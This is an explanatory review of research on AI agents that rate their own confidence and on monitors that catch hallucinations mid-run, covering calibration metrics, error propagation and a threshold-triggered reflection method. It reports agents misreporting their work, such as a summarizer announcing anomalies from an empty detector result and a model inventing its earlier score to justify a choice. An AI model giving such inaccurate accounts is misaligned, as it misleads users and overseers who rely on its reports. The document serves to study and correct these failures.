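# Confidence-triggered self-monitoring and mid-run hallucination detection in language-model agents

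## What do self-monitoring, confidence thresholds and hallucination mean for an AI agent?

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. It reasons, calls a tool such as a database or a search engine, reads the result, and repeats. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools and repeats the loop without human intervention. Because each step builds on earlier ones, an early false statement can misdirect much of the work that follows. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One has the agent rate its own confidence at every step and stop to reconsider when the rating drops too low. The other adds a separate monitor that checks the steps for hallucinations (content that the evidence, the task or the facts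 do not support) while the agent is still running.

### An empty result and a confident answer

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of a small failure by an AI agent. The team, from IBM and Columbia University, collected 225 such records from AssetOpsBench, a simulated industrial site where agents look after equipment. In this record, a user asks whether the condenser water flow of Chiller 6 showed any anomalies in the week of 27 April 2020.

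The first agent downloads the sensor history, lists the file's contents and confirms that the water-flow channel is there. A second agent, which handles time series, runs an anomaly detector on that channel. The detector returns an empty string, not a result of "no anomalies". A summarizing agent then begins its thought with "Based on the results" and gives the final answer, "Yes, anomalies were detected in Chiller 6's Condenser Water Flow".

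Each turn of thought, action and observation is a step, and the four steps together are a run. Papers often call the record of a run a trajectory. Three agents share this run, but one agent working alone could fail in the same way.

The fault lies between the third and fourth steps, where the agent treated a missing result as a finding. Only someone who reads the record can see this, because the final answer names the right chiller and the right week and resembles what a working detector would find. The answer might even be true, since the flow may well have been irregular that week, and a grader would pass it if the answer key happened to be "yes".

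### What counts as a hallucination

Badave and colleagues define hallucination by checking each thought and action against everything the tools have returned so far, the task specification, and the role of the agent concerned. Content that fails against any one of these is a hallucination. To pass, every entity, value and claim must appear in the material or follow from it. This is severe if taken literally, because no tool has returned anything at the first step, so any fact the model brings from its training would fail. The human reviewers used a more forgiving rule and counted a failure as a hallucination only when there was clear evidence of fabrication.

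That rule separates hallucinations from tool failures and poor choices. The empty output in the chiller run was a tool failure. If the summarizing agent had answered that the detector produced no result, the run would still have failed its user, but it would have contained no hallucination. An agent that picks a clumsy tool when a better one is available makes a poor choice and wastes effort, but it doesn't invent anything. The reviewers also did not count repetition or self-correction as hallucinations.

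Reasoning errors are harder to classify. Suppose an agent reads a temperature of 32°C, has a stated limit of 40°C, and concludes that the chiller is overheating. Badave and colleagues count this as hallucination because the premises don't support the conclusion, though the agent has invented no data. Many people would call it bad logic and reserve "hallucination" for invented facts. A monitor should stop the run in either case, but an invented reading should be replaced with a new tool call, while a bad inference can be fixed by rechecking the readings the agent already has.

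Their scheme has five types. The shares below are of the 247 labels that human reviewers assigned.

| Type | What goes wrong | What a checker has to read | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim contradicts the actual data | The step itself and the true data | 26.3% |
| Referential | The agent cites an entity or earlier result that appears nowhere in the record | The earlier steps as well | 6.9% |
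| Logical | A conclusion does not follow from its premises, even correct ones | The earlier steps as well | 8.5% |
| Procedural | The agent skips, reorders or invents a required step, or claims to have finished one it never ran | The earlier steps and the prescribed workflow | 38.5% |
| Scope | An agent acts or makes claims outside its role, even if the content is right | All of the above and each agent's role | 19.8% |

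The third column measures how much a checker must read, which is a poor guide to difficulty. An automated judge on the same dataset did worst on the referential and logical types, not on scope. Almost half of the hallucinated runs (48.7%) showed more than one type. The chiller run is labelled procedural for claiming a finished analysis and factual for asserting an anomaly. The factual label is a little loose, because an empty result fails to support the claim but does not contradict it.

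What counts as a hallucination also varies between documents. The prompt for the automated judge defines "scope" as answering a different question from the one the user asked, which differs from the formal definition. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an even broader definition. In its audit of agents that search the web and write reports, an agent also hallucinates when it retrieves relevant evidence but ignores it, or drops one of the user's restrictions. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without first comparing the definitions.

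### Monitoring and control

The vocabulary for both remedies comes from psychology, where metacognition means judging one's own thinking and changing course because of that judgement. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided the mind's work into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of how the task is going. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, which uses control to start, continue or stop actions at the object level. They compared monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Control brings back no information about the object level, so it needs monitoring to guide it. Monitoring is possible without control, but it then has no effect on the task.

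Monitoring can steer behaviour even when it is inaccurate. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which students had to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it on a test. The students did stop when they felt sure, but they then recalled only 49% of the items.

In the self-rating design, one model occupies both levels. It does the monitoring when the harness prompts it for the probability that its latest step is right, known as verbalized confidence. The harness then exercises control by comparing this number with a threshold, τ, and making the model reconsider before it acts if the number is lower. Some versions, called dual-process, switch at that point from a quick default mode to a slower reflective one.

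The other design puts the meta level outside the agent, in a monitor layer. This may be a second language model, a set of rules, or a probe (a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations). It usually scores risk rather than confidence, so it intervenes when the score rises above a threshold, not when it falls below one. A monitor layer that can halt the run has control, but one that only writes to a log for engineers to read later just observes, which makes it a spy in Nelson and Narens's sense, however good its detection.

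A model that rates its own steps may repeat its mistakes in the rating. If it mistook an empty string for a finding, for example, it may still report 95% confidence in that step. A separate monitor won't necessarily make the same mistake, but it may lack the context to know what the step was for.

A language model can also have one half of metacognition, monitoring or control, without the other. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 models 524 test items and, after most answers, let them keep or withdraw the answer. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than nine in ten, although almost all of its answers were correct. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones, which is the behaviour a confidence threshold needs. Cacioli reads the behaviour of the five models that kept nearly everything as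 consistent with monitoring without control. That may be right, but a model that could not tell which of its answers were wrong would behave the same way.

In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and found no settled definition of metacognition. Many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. Such a procedure may help, but on its own it does not show that the model could tell its good steps from its bad ones.

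### How to tell a good monitor from a bad one

Two properties of an agent's confidence scores matter, and they are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the steps it rates at 80% are right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the scores separate right steps from wrong ones, even if the scores are too high or too low overall.

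The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the steps into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (steps in bin ÷ all steps) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen wrong step lower confidence than a randomly chosen right step, with ties counting half. A monitor that assigns confidence at random would be expected to score 0.5, and one that always gives wrong steps lower confidence than right steps scores 1.

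If an agent takes 100 steps, 20 of them wrong, and its monitor outputs "80% sure" every time, all 100 steps land in one bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero. The monitor is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because every pair of steps is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. No value of τ separates the wrong steps from the right ones. At 0.7 the monitor never intervenes, and at 0.9 it intervenes on all 100 steps.

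A second monitor rates the 80 right steps at 95% and the 20 wrong ones at 75%. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.19, which is poor, and anyone who took "75%" at face value would trust steps that are always wrong. Yet its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.85 flags every wrong step and no right ones. Discrimination is what matters for triggering an intervention. Calibration matters when someone chooses τ by treating the score as a probability, for instance by deciding to recheck any step with less than a 90% chance of being right.

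Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold τ. Recall is the share of hallucinations it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound steps it flags. For a monitor that scores risk, lowering τ can raise both rates and never reduces either. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, meaning how common hallucinations are. For example, a monitor might have 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If 20 of 100 steps contain hallucinations, it flags 16 of those 20 and 8 sound steps, so a third of its alarms are false. If 20 of 1,000 steps contain hallucinations, it flags 16 of those 20 and 98 sound steps, so about six in seven alarms are false.

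A high base rate has the opposite effect and can make a monitor look better than it is. Human reviewers found a hallucination in 68.3% of the runs that Badave and colleagues collected. A detector that flags every run would therefore have a recall of 100%, and 68.3% of its alarms would be correct. Its F1 score, a common average of those two figures, would be 0.812, even though its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

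The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per run. If one flagged step flags the whole run, small error rates add up. With a 5% false positive rate per step and independent errors, a 20-step run with no mistakes has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. An agent that stops to reconsider at every alarm will often do so when nothing is wrong.

### How an early error becomes context

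The simplest explanation for why long runs fail is that independent errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the run length at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). The success rate falls to 50% at about 69 steps for an agent with 99% accuracy per step, and at about 693 steps for one with 99.9%.

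Sinha and colleagues then showed that a model's errors are not independent across turns. They gave a model a dictionary pairing words with whole numbers, then one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the change from one turn to the next, so carrying forward a wrong total did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, even for very large models that were almost perfect when the history had no errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models are trained largely to continue the text they are given, so a history full of errors prompts more of them.

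Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before each answer, were an exception. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The harness removed their old reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may fully explain the result. For models without thinking, deleting the earlier history helped, but prompting them to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

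Reasoning models can also be influenced by earlier errors in their context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave such models wrong solutions and found that their new attempts leaned towards errors of a similar structure, even when the context explicitly signalled that the solutions were wrong. Fine-tuning and cleaning the context each helped in part, but neither restored the performance of a fresh start. The result may differ from that of the running-total task because a model has little reason to consult old answers when keeping a running total, but more reason to draw on a failed solution to a hard problem. Whatever the explanation, flagging a bad step mid-run may not be enough if the step stays in the context.

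Errors also spread when a later step takes a false claim as its premise. AssetOpsBench includes an agent for maintenance work orders. If that agent had acted next in the chiller run, it could have ordered an inspection, which would have been sensible given the record. The printed record even has the false answer in the observation field, so it would be among the evidence available to a later step. A monitor that checks each step only against the record would then have no basis for flagging the order.

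It is less clear how often agents act on their own earlier hallucinations in practice. Zhan and colleagues tested commercial and open-source research agents on queries chosen because they tend to provoke hallucinations, and found that between about 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions were based on earlier hallucinated claims. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the run. Late errors made up a larger share in Salesforce's open-source agent.

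Errors can also fade during a run. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, passed answers along chains of three language models, each of which saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The average hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first model to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each model in these chains could revise the earlier text, whereas an agent that has already sent an email or closed a valve can't undo the action by revising its answer. "Mid-run" therefore has to mean before the final answer or the next irreversible action, whichever comes first.

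Two questions remain open for both designs. The first is whether they still work in real use after a developer has tuned τ, or trained a model to monitor itself, on benchmark tasks with known answers. In real use, the right answer is usually unknown when the agent acts, and the mix of tasks and the base rate of errors may be quite different. The second is whether a monitor can raise a reliable alarm in a gap as short as the one in the chiller run, where a single step separated the empty result from the false answer, and whether stopping the run there achieves more than checking the finished work.

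## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong, and do they act on it?

An agent that reconsiders when its confidence is low needs a confidence score that drops when it is wrong and a mechanism that responds to the drop. Recent experiments suggest that many language models can produce such a score, at least on exam-style questions, but that they act on it unevenly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from single questions with known answers, not from the steps of an agent's run.

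### Where a confidence score comes from

Developers usually get a confidence score from token probabilities, from agreement among repeated samples, or by asking the model.

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the option it picks can serve as its confidence. These raw probabilities are often too high. A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities:

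p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

Here z_i is the raw score of option i, and T is the constant that gives the lowest calibration error on a separate set of questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o needed T = 4.1 on factual questions. If there are only two options and their raw scores differ by 4.1, this correction lowers the confidence in the higher-scoring option from 98% to 73%. Token probabilities work less well for free text, because the probability of an answer is split among its many wordings. Some providers also don't release them.

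A developer can estimate a model's confidence from its text alone by asking the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and measuring the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used this method for three Claude models that don't return token probabilities. More samples require more compute, and with free-text answers someone has to decide which ones match.

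To measure verbalized confidence, Kumaran and colleagues made one more request, showing each model the question and its own earlier answer and asking it to pick one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Ackerman traces research on models' calibration back at least to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced the term P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

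These scores can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability measures how likely the next token is, given the text so far. If a model has just written a long argument for option B, "B" is almost certain to follow, even if the argument is bad. Ackerman found that models in thinking mode tended to put nearly all the probability on one option. Fresh samples each contain a new argument, so they can show that other arguments lead to different answers. But the samples can also all repeat the same mistake. If every sample in the chiller run had treated the empty string as a finding, they would all have agreed.

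When a model states its confidence, it generates new text about its answer, and that text may reflect how hard such questions look more than how the model reached the answer. Ackerman compared models' ratings of their own chances with their choices in a game. The ratings mostly followed visible signs of difficulty more closely than the choices did, and followed the models' token-level uncertainty less closely. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, verbalized and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and the verbalized ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

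### Changing a model's confidence from inside

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use confidence when deciding not to answer. They turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into a four-option quiz. The models first answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain, which gave a confidence score for each question. The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that urged the models to choose it if no answer looked clearly correct.

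GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to abstain or answer.

Even so, GPT-4o was poor at choosing which questions to answer. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer everything, and only 69.1% right on the 434 questions it chose to answer. Its token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. With an AUROC that high on these questions, a harness that kept only the 434 most confident answers would have had at least 80% right. The prompt may explain part of the gap, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

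This correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so the team altered a model's activations directly. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The team used Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose open weights allow access to them, and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it answered. They ranked questions by the gap between the model's confidence in the best real option and its confidence in abstaining, and took 25 with a large gap and 25 with a small one. They then subtracted the small-gap group's average activations from the large-gap group's to get a steering vector. On 500 other questions, they added this vector at one layer to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence.

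Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence. The drop from 66.5% to 7.0% is therefore between two opposite interventions, and high-confidence steering accounts for about 21 points of it.

The team built the vector only from questions Gemma had answered correctly, so the vector could not simply encode the difference between right and wrong answers. They balanced the option numbers Gemma had picked, so it could not encode a preference for a particular number, such as "3". They also compared each steered question with the same question unsteered. Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given route, they attributed 67.1% of the effect of steering to confidence moving between the abstain option and the real ones, and another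 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

The mediation result is limited because the steering vector may encode readiness to answer as much as any estimate of being right. Gemma abstains when "5" is its most probable answer, and the probability of "5" went into both the steering vector and the measure of shifted confidence. As steering raised the share of questions answered from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If Gemma had mainly been withholding wrong answers, its accuracy should have been much higher when it answered fewer questions. A probe trained on the activations just before the answer also did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59. Gemma's confidence, or something close to it, clearly drives abstention, but it only weakly predicts which answers are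 wrong.

### Two games that need no self-report

A model trained on human writing can produce convincing remarks about its own uncertainty even if they don't reflect anything inside it. Ackerman therefore adapted tests from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. He ran two games on 17 models, most released in 2024 and 2025, using science questions from the GPQA benchmark and factual questions from SimpleQA. Each set came in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

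In the Delegate Game, the prompt shows 50 earlier questions and whether a simulated teammate got each one right. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A model with usable confidence should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for visible clues such as topic, length and rated difficulty.

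Many models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation never went above about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Comparing delegation with wrong answers is a strict test, because a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman compared the models' choices with their token-level uncertainty instead, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5. More recent models generally did better.

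These choices seldom helped the team. A model that used its own confidence and a fair estimate of its teammate's ability should score higher than either would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models had a usable signal but a badly placed threshold. In an earlier interim report on the games, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, GPT-4o answered too often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often. Visible clues also misled several models, which delegated factual questions with numerical answers although they did better than average on those.

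The models' explanations were no more reliable. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices, the model sometimes made up its score on the 50 earlier questions. In one response it claimed 11 correct answers and delegated, and in others it claimed 32 and answered. An engineer who read only one of these explanations would probably find it sensible.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a question from the earlier test and tells the model, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. It then asks for a different answer without showing the old one, so the model can reliably avoid repeating itself only by working out what it would have said. Any change of prompt alters some answers, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the prompt claimed that the earlier answer had been lost. The score is

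(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) ÷ (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that always changed its answer would score 1. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that Ackerman could not attribute to random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise. An agent told to try something different may therefore repeat its answer if the harness doesn't show the model what it said before.

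### Confidence and effort

An agent also has to decide how much work to put into a step. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, to rate their chance of success on 100 problems before and after attempting each one.

Accuracy generally rose with both confidence ratings. The rating given after solving had an AUROC of 0.873 in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 0.655 in Gemma 4. The relationship between confidence and reasoning length varied across models. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more. Cao and colleagues conclude that models can estimate whether they are likely to be right but don't reliably use that estimate to decide how much effort to spend.

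The paper's title seems too strong for Anthropic's models, because they write less when they are sure, which is one way of acting on confidence. The rating given after solving could not have affected the length of reasoning that was already finished, so only the earlier rating is relevant to control. More effort is also not always the right response to low confidence. In Nelson and Narens's account of memory, which the paper draws on, a person with little feeling of knowing an answer may sensibly stop searching for it.

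Cao and colleagues then built a harness that uses the ratings to decide whether the model should stop or try again. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is asked in which Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Before it is allowed to work on the question, it rates its chance of knowing the answer at 0.30. It then answers Nghe An and rates that answer at 0.18. A small classifier makes the decision from these two numbers. The team had fitted it on 100 separate problems with known answers, so that it learned which pairs of ratings tend to go with correct answers from this model.

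Here the model has to try again. The new prompt includes the earlier answer, its rating and the reason for the rating, but not the earlier reasoning. In its remaining three attempts, the model answers Nam Dinh, Ninh Binh and Thai Binh. A fresh copy of the model then reads all four attempts, without the ratings, and has to choose one. It correctly chooses Nam Dinh.

On 1,859 problems in science, coding and visual reasoning, the harness raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It averaged 2.4 attempts per problem, and the cost per problem rose from $0.29 to $0.78. A simpler method, which made four attempts at every problem and had a model produce a final answer from them, reached 53.7% and cost $1.42.

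It is less certain how much of the gain comes from confidence. On a subset of 100 problems, Sonnet got 44.0% right with one attempt and 47.0% with the harness. When the team retried problems at random, with the same average number of attempts, it got 45.7%. Random retries therefore account for more than half of the three-point gain on this subset, and the remaining 1.3 points are well within the noise for so small a sample. The ratings made a clearer difference to when the harness stopped. First attempts that it accepted were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random.

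The benefit also depended on how confident the model was at first. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones. Ratings hardly varied between attempts at the same problem, so they were of little use for choosing among them. Picking the highest-rated attempt gave 44.0% accuracy on the subset, no better than a single attempt. Showing the model its full earlier reasoning lowered accuracy to 40.0%. This fits the finding in *Contextual Drag* that failed solutions bias new attempts towards similar errors, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

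### Answering, abstaining and trying harder

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models use confidence to control their behaviour, while Cao and colleagues conclude that they mostly don't. Liu and colleagues describe a similar split in the wider field, where some studies report behaviour that resembles metacognition and others find that models are far from making effective confidence judgments.

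The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different decisions. Kumaran and colleagues offered abstention as a numbered option, and the model chose it with a single token, at a point where its activations carried information about confidence. The other study didn't offer its models a choice of how long to think, and the length of the reasoning depends on many tokens. A confidence signal can therefore affect whether a model answers a question without affecting how long it reasons. But neither study measured both decisions in the same model. Kumaran and colleagues used models that answered without reasoning first, so differences between models may explain part of the contrast.

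Kumaran and colleagues' results are also closer to Ackerman's than the wording suggests. They report that confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor of abstention, but their model of GPT-4o's choices fitted loosely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 for confidence alone (1 would be a perfect fit). Ackerman found that visible clues mattered as much as confidence in many cases. One of his clues was the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, which Kumaran and colleagues did not test. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their finding that confidence guided abstention in every model they analysed is therefore weak evidence about models that almost never abstain, like the five in Cacioli's tests that kept nearly every answer.

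The simplest way to add an explicit trigger is to write it into the prompt, for example by telling the agent to reconsider whenever it is less than 80% sure. Kumaran and colleagues' last experiment suggests this is unreliable. They told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence and varied that level from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the stated threshold, but GPT-4o followed it only loosely. When its measured confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it abstained about half the time, even though the instruction called for an answer. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the team tried 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

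Having the harness collect the score and compare it with the threshold in ordinary code is safer. The developer also needs to set the threshold separately for each model. GPT-OSS's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than Sonnet 4.6's did, but they were much further from its real success rate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.408 against Sonnet's 0.112. A threshold chosen for Sonnet would therefore probably work poorly on GPT-OSS.

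Moving the comparison into code does not improve the score, so a step that is wrong but highly rated will still pass the check. A trigger also gives the model extra attempts, so a fair test should compare it with random retries that use the same amount of compute. It is also unclear whether confidence in a whole coding task behaves the same way, or whether training a model to predict its own accuracy would give a better score. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested their harness on agents, where it would have to hold back each action until the step was rated.

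## How does a confidence threshold trigger self-correction?

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a dual-process agent that reconsiders an action only when its confidence is below the threshold τ. The method, from Salesforce, needs no training, only prompts and ordinary code around the model.

### From a stated doubt to a new action

At every step, the harness ends the prompt by asking the model for its next action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation of that confidence. The explanation should cover the model's concerns, any missing information and the other actions it considered. The harness keeps these answers in the agent's memory, so the model reads its earlier doubts when it chooses later actions. The memory doesn't block any actions, but Zhang and colleagues expect a recorded doubt to make the model more likely to gather information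 and less likely to press on.

The harness then compares the confidence with the threshold τ, which is 0.85 by default and 0.95 for research tasks. If the confidence is at or above τ, the harness carries out the action. If it is lower, the harness discards the action before it has any effect and starts a reflection. It shows the model the rejected response, the rating and the explanation, and asks for three new responses in parallel that deal with the stated concerns, with some randomness so that they can differ. If the model still rates an attempt below τ, it can revise that attempt for up to three rounds.

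The paper includes the log of one household task, in which the agent has to examine a bowl using a desk lamp. It finds the bowl on a desk, but no lamp. A baseline agent without reflection keeps picking up the bowl, putting it back and looking at the desk until it reaches the 50-step limit. Its stated confidence never falls below 0.65 and is 0.85 at the last step.

The agent with reflection gets out of this loop at its fourth step. It proposes to look around once more, rates that action 0.80, and explains that looking again probably won't help because the lamp isn't there. In the three attempts, it suggests examining the desk, going to a side table and going to a shelf. The harness chooses the shelf, and the agent later finds the lamp at a dresser and finishes after ten actions.

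Two earlier reflections in the same log were less useful. At its second step, the agent initially chose to examine the desk, with a confidence of 0.8. After reflection, it looked around instead, with a confidence of 0.9. At the next step, it initially chose to look around (0.8), then examined the desk after reflection (0.9). Each reflection only replaced one unhelpful action with another, but the agent's confidence rose both times.

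### Scoring the three attempts

To choose among the attempts, the harness gives each distinct action a consistency-weighted score:

S(a) = (sum of the confidences of the attempts that chose a) ÷ N

N is the number of attempts, normally three. An action's score is the share of attempts that chose it, multiplied by their average confidence. Suppose two attempts choose action A, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and one chooses action B, with 0.95. A scores (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.53 and B scores 0.95 ÷ 3 = 0.32, so the agent does A. If the agent had followed the single most confident attempt, it would have done B.

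Weighting by agreement protects against a single overconfident attempt, but not against a mistake all three share. It also doesn't help when all three attempts differ, as they did in the bowl task. The shelf won that task with a confidence of 0.85, which becomes a score of only 0.28 after weighting.

If the agent is working with a short memory of its last five steps, a low score also makes the harness load the full history and repeat the reflection once. According to the main text, this happens when the winning score is below τ. If only two of three attempts agree, their score can't exceed 0.67, even if both are completely certain. Any disagreement therefore forces a reload at every threshold the team tested, since the lowest was 0.8. With τ at 0.9, unanimous agreement also forces a reload if the average confidence is below 0.9.

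The rule in the appendix is different and appears to compare τ with the best attempt's own confidence, so an attempt rated 0.9 would pass. Anyone rebuilding the method has to pick one of these rules, and the choice affects how often the agent rereads its history. Zhang and colleagues report that reloading added 17.9 points to GPT-5.1's success rate in the short-memory setting. Some of that gain probably comes from restoring information that was missing in that setting.

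The threshold controls how much work goes into choosing an action, but after the last reflection, the agent carries out the winning action whatever its score. The method has no option to stop or ask a person for help.

### Results on household and shopping tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 140 tasks in each of two benchmarks: ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store with over a million products.

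| Method | How it works | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Reasons, acts and reads the result, with no self-check | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Self-Reflection | Checks every action before taking it | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Reflexion | Makes a third attempt using notes from two failed ones | 67.9% | 30.7% |
| Repeated sampling | Samples six responses per step and takes the most common action | 69.5% | 37.1% |
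| Memory only | Keeps ratings and explanations but never reflects | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection only | Reflects below τ but doesn't keep the ratings | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Full dual-process method | Does both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The paper's text gives 42.5% for the full method on WebShop, but the 13.6-point gain in the same sentence fits 42.9%.

Repeated sampling alone achieves more than half of the full dual-process method's gain over ReAct on both benchmarks. The full method leads repeated sampling by 4.8 points on ALFWorld and 5.8 on WebShop, or about seven and eight tasks. With 140 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain either lead. The 69.5% figure doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 140, since 97 would be 69.3% and 98 would be 70.0%. It may be an average over several runs or a misprint. The full method probably needed fewer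 samples than repeated sampling, though, because it draws extra ones only when confidence is low.

Most of the gain comes from reflection. On each benchmark, reflection alone solved 13 more tasks than ReAct, and memory alone solved three more.

Zhang and colleagues also write that their method corrects 14.3% of ReAct's failures and turns 3.6% of its successes into failures. These percentages can't be right as described. ReAct solved 89 of the 140 ALFWorld tasks and failed 51, so the method would have corrected about seven failures and caused about three new ones. Its success rate would then be about 66%, not 74.3%.

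The appendix confirms the count of 140 tasks and divides them into four groups. Both agents succeeded on 60.0% of the tasks, both failed on 22.1%, only the dual-process agent succeeded on 14.3%, and only ReAct succeeded on 3.6%. The dual-process agent therefore solved 20 tasks that ReAct failed and failed five that ReAct solved. This raises the number solved from 89 to 104, which matches the success rates. The dual-process agent solved 39% of the tasks ReAct failed and failed 5.6% of those ReAct solved.

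If reflection were as likely to spoil a task as to rescue it, a split at least as uneven as 20 to five would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The improvement over ReAct is therefore probably real, but the lead over repeated sampling is less certain. In one of the spoiled tasks, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was just below the threshold, which triggered reflection. It then considered whether the pen was a pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps.

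Two later papers retested parts of the method. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested the memory without the reflection. In the comparison runs, the agent still stated its ratings and explanations, but the harness didn't keep them. Memory raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 57.5% to 68.5% on ALFWorld and from 31.9% to 41.8% on WebShop, but the other four models did 2 to 12 points worse on ALFWorld with it. Averaged over five models and five benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% to 27.8%. Each result comes from a single run of about 100 tasks, so the individual differences are noisy.

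*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) kept the low-confidence trigger but dropped the memory, which had doubled the agent's token output. The memory was meant to prevent loops, but none of the paper's tasks got stuck in one. Neither retest included the three parallel attempts, although reflection accounts for most of the original gain.

### Results on research reports

The team also tried the method on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks. They added it to an existing system in which a planner splits the user's question into smaller ones and other agents search for answers. The trigger acts only on the plan, before any searching starts.

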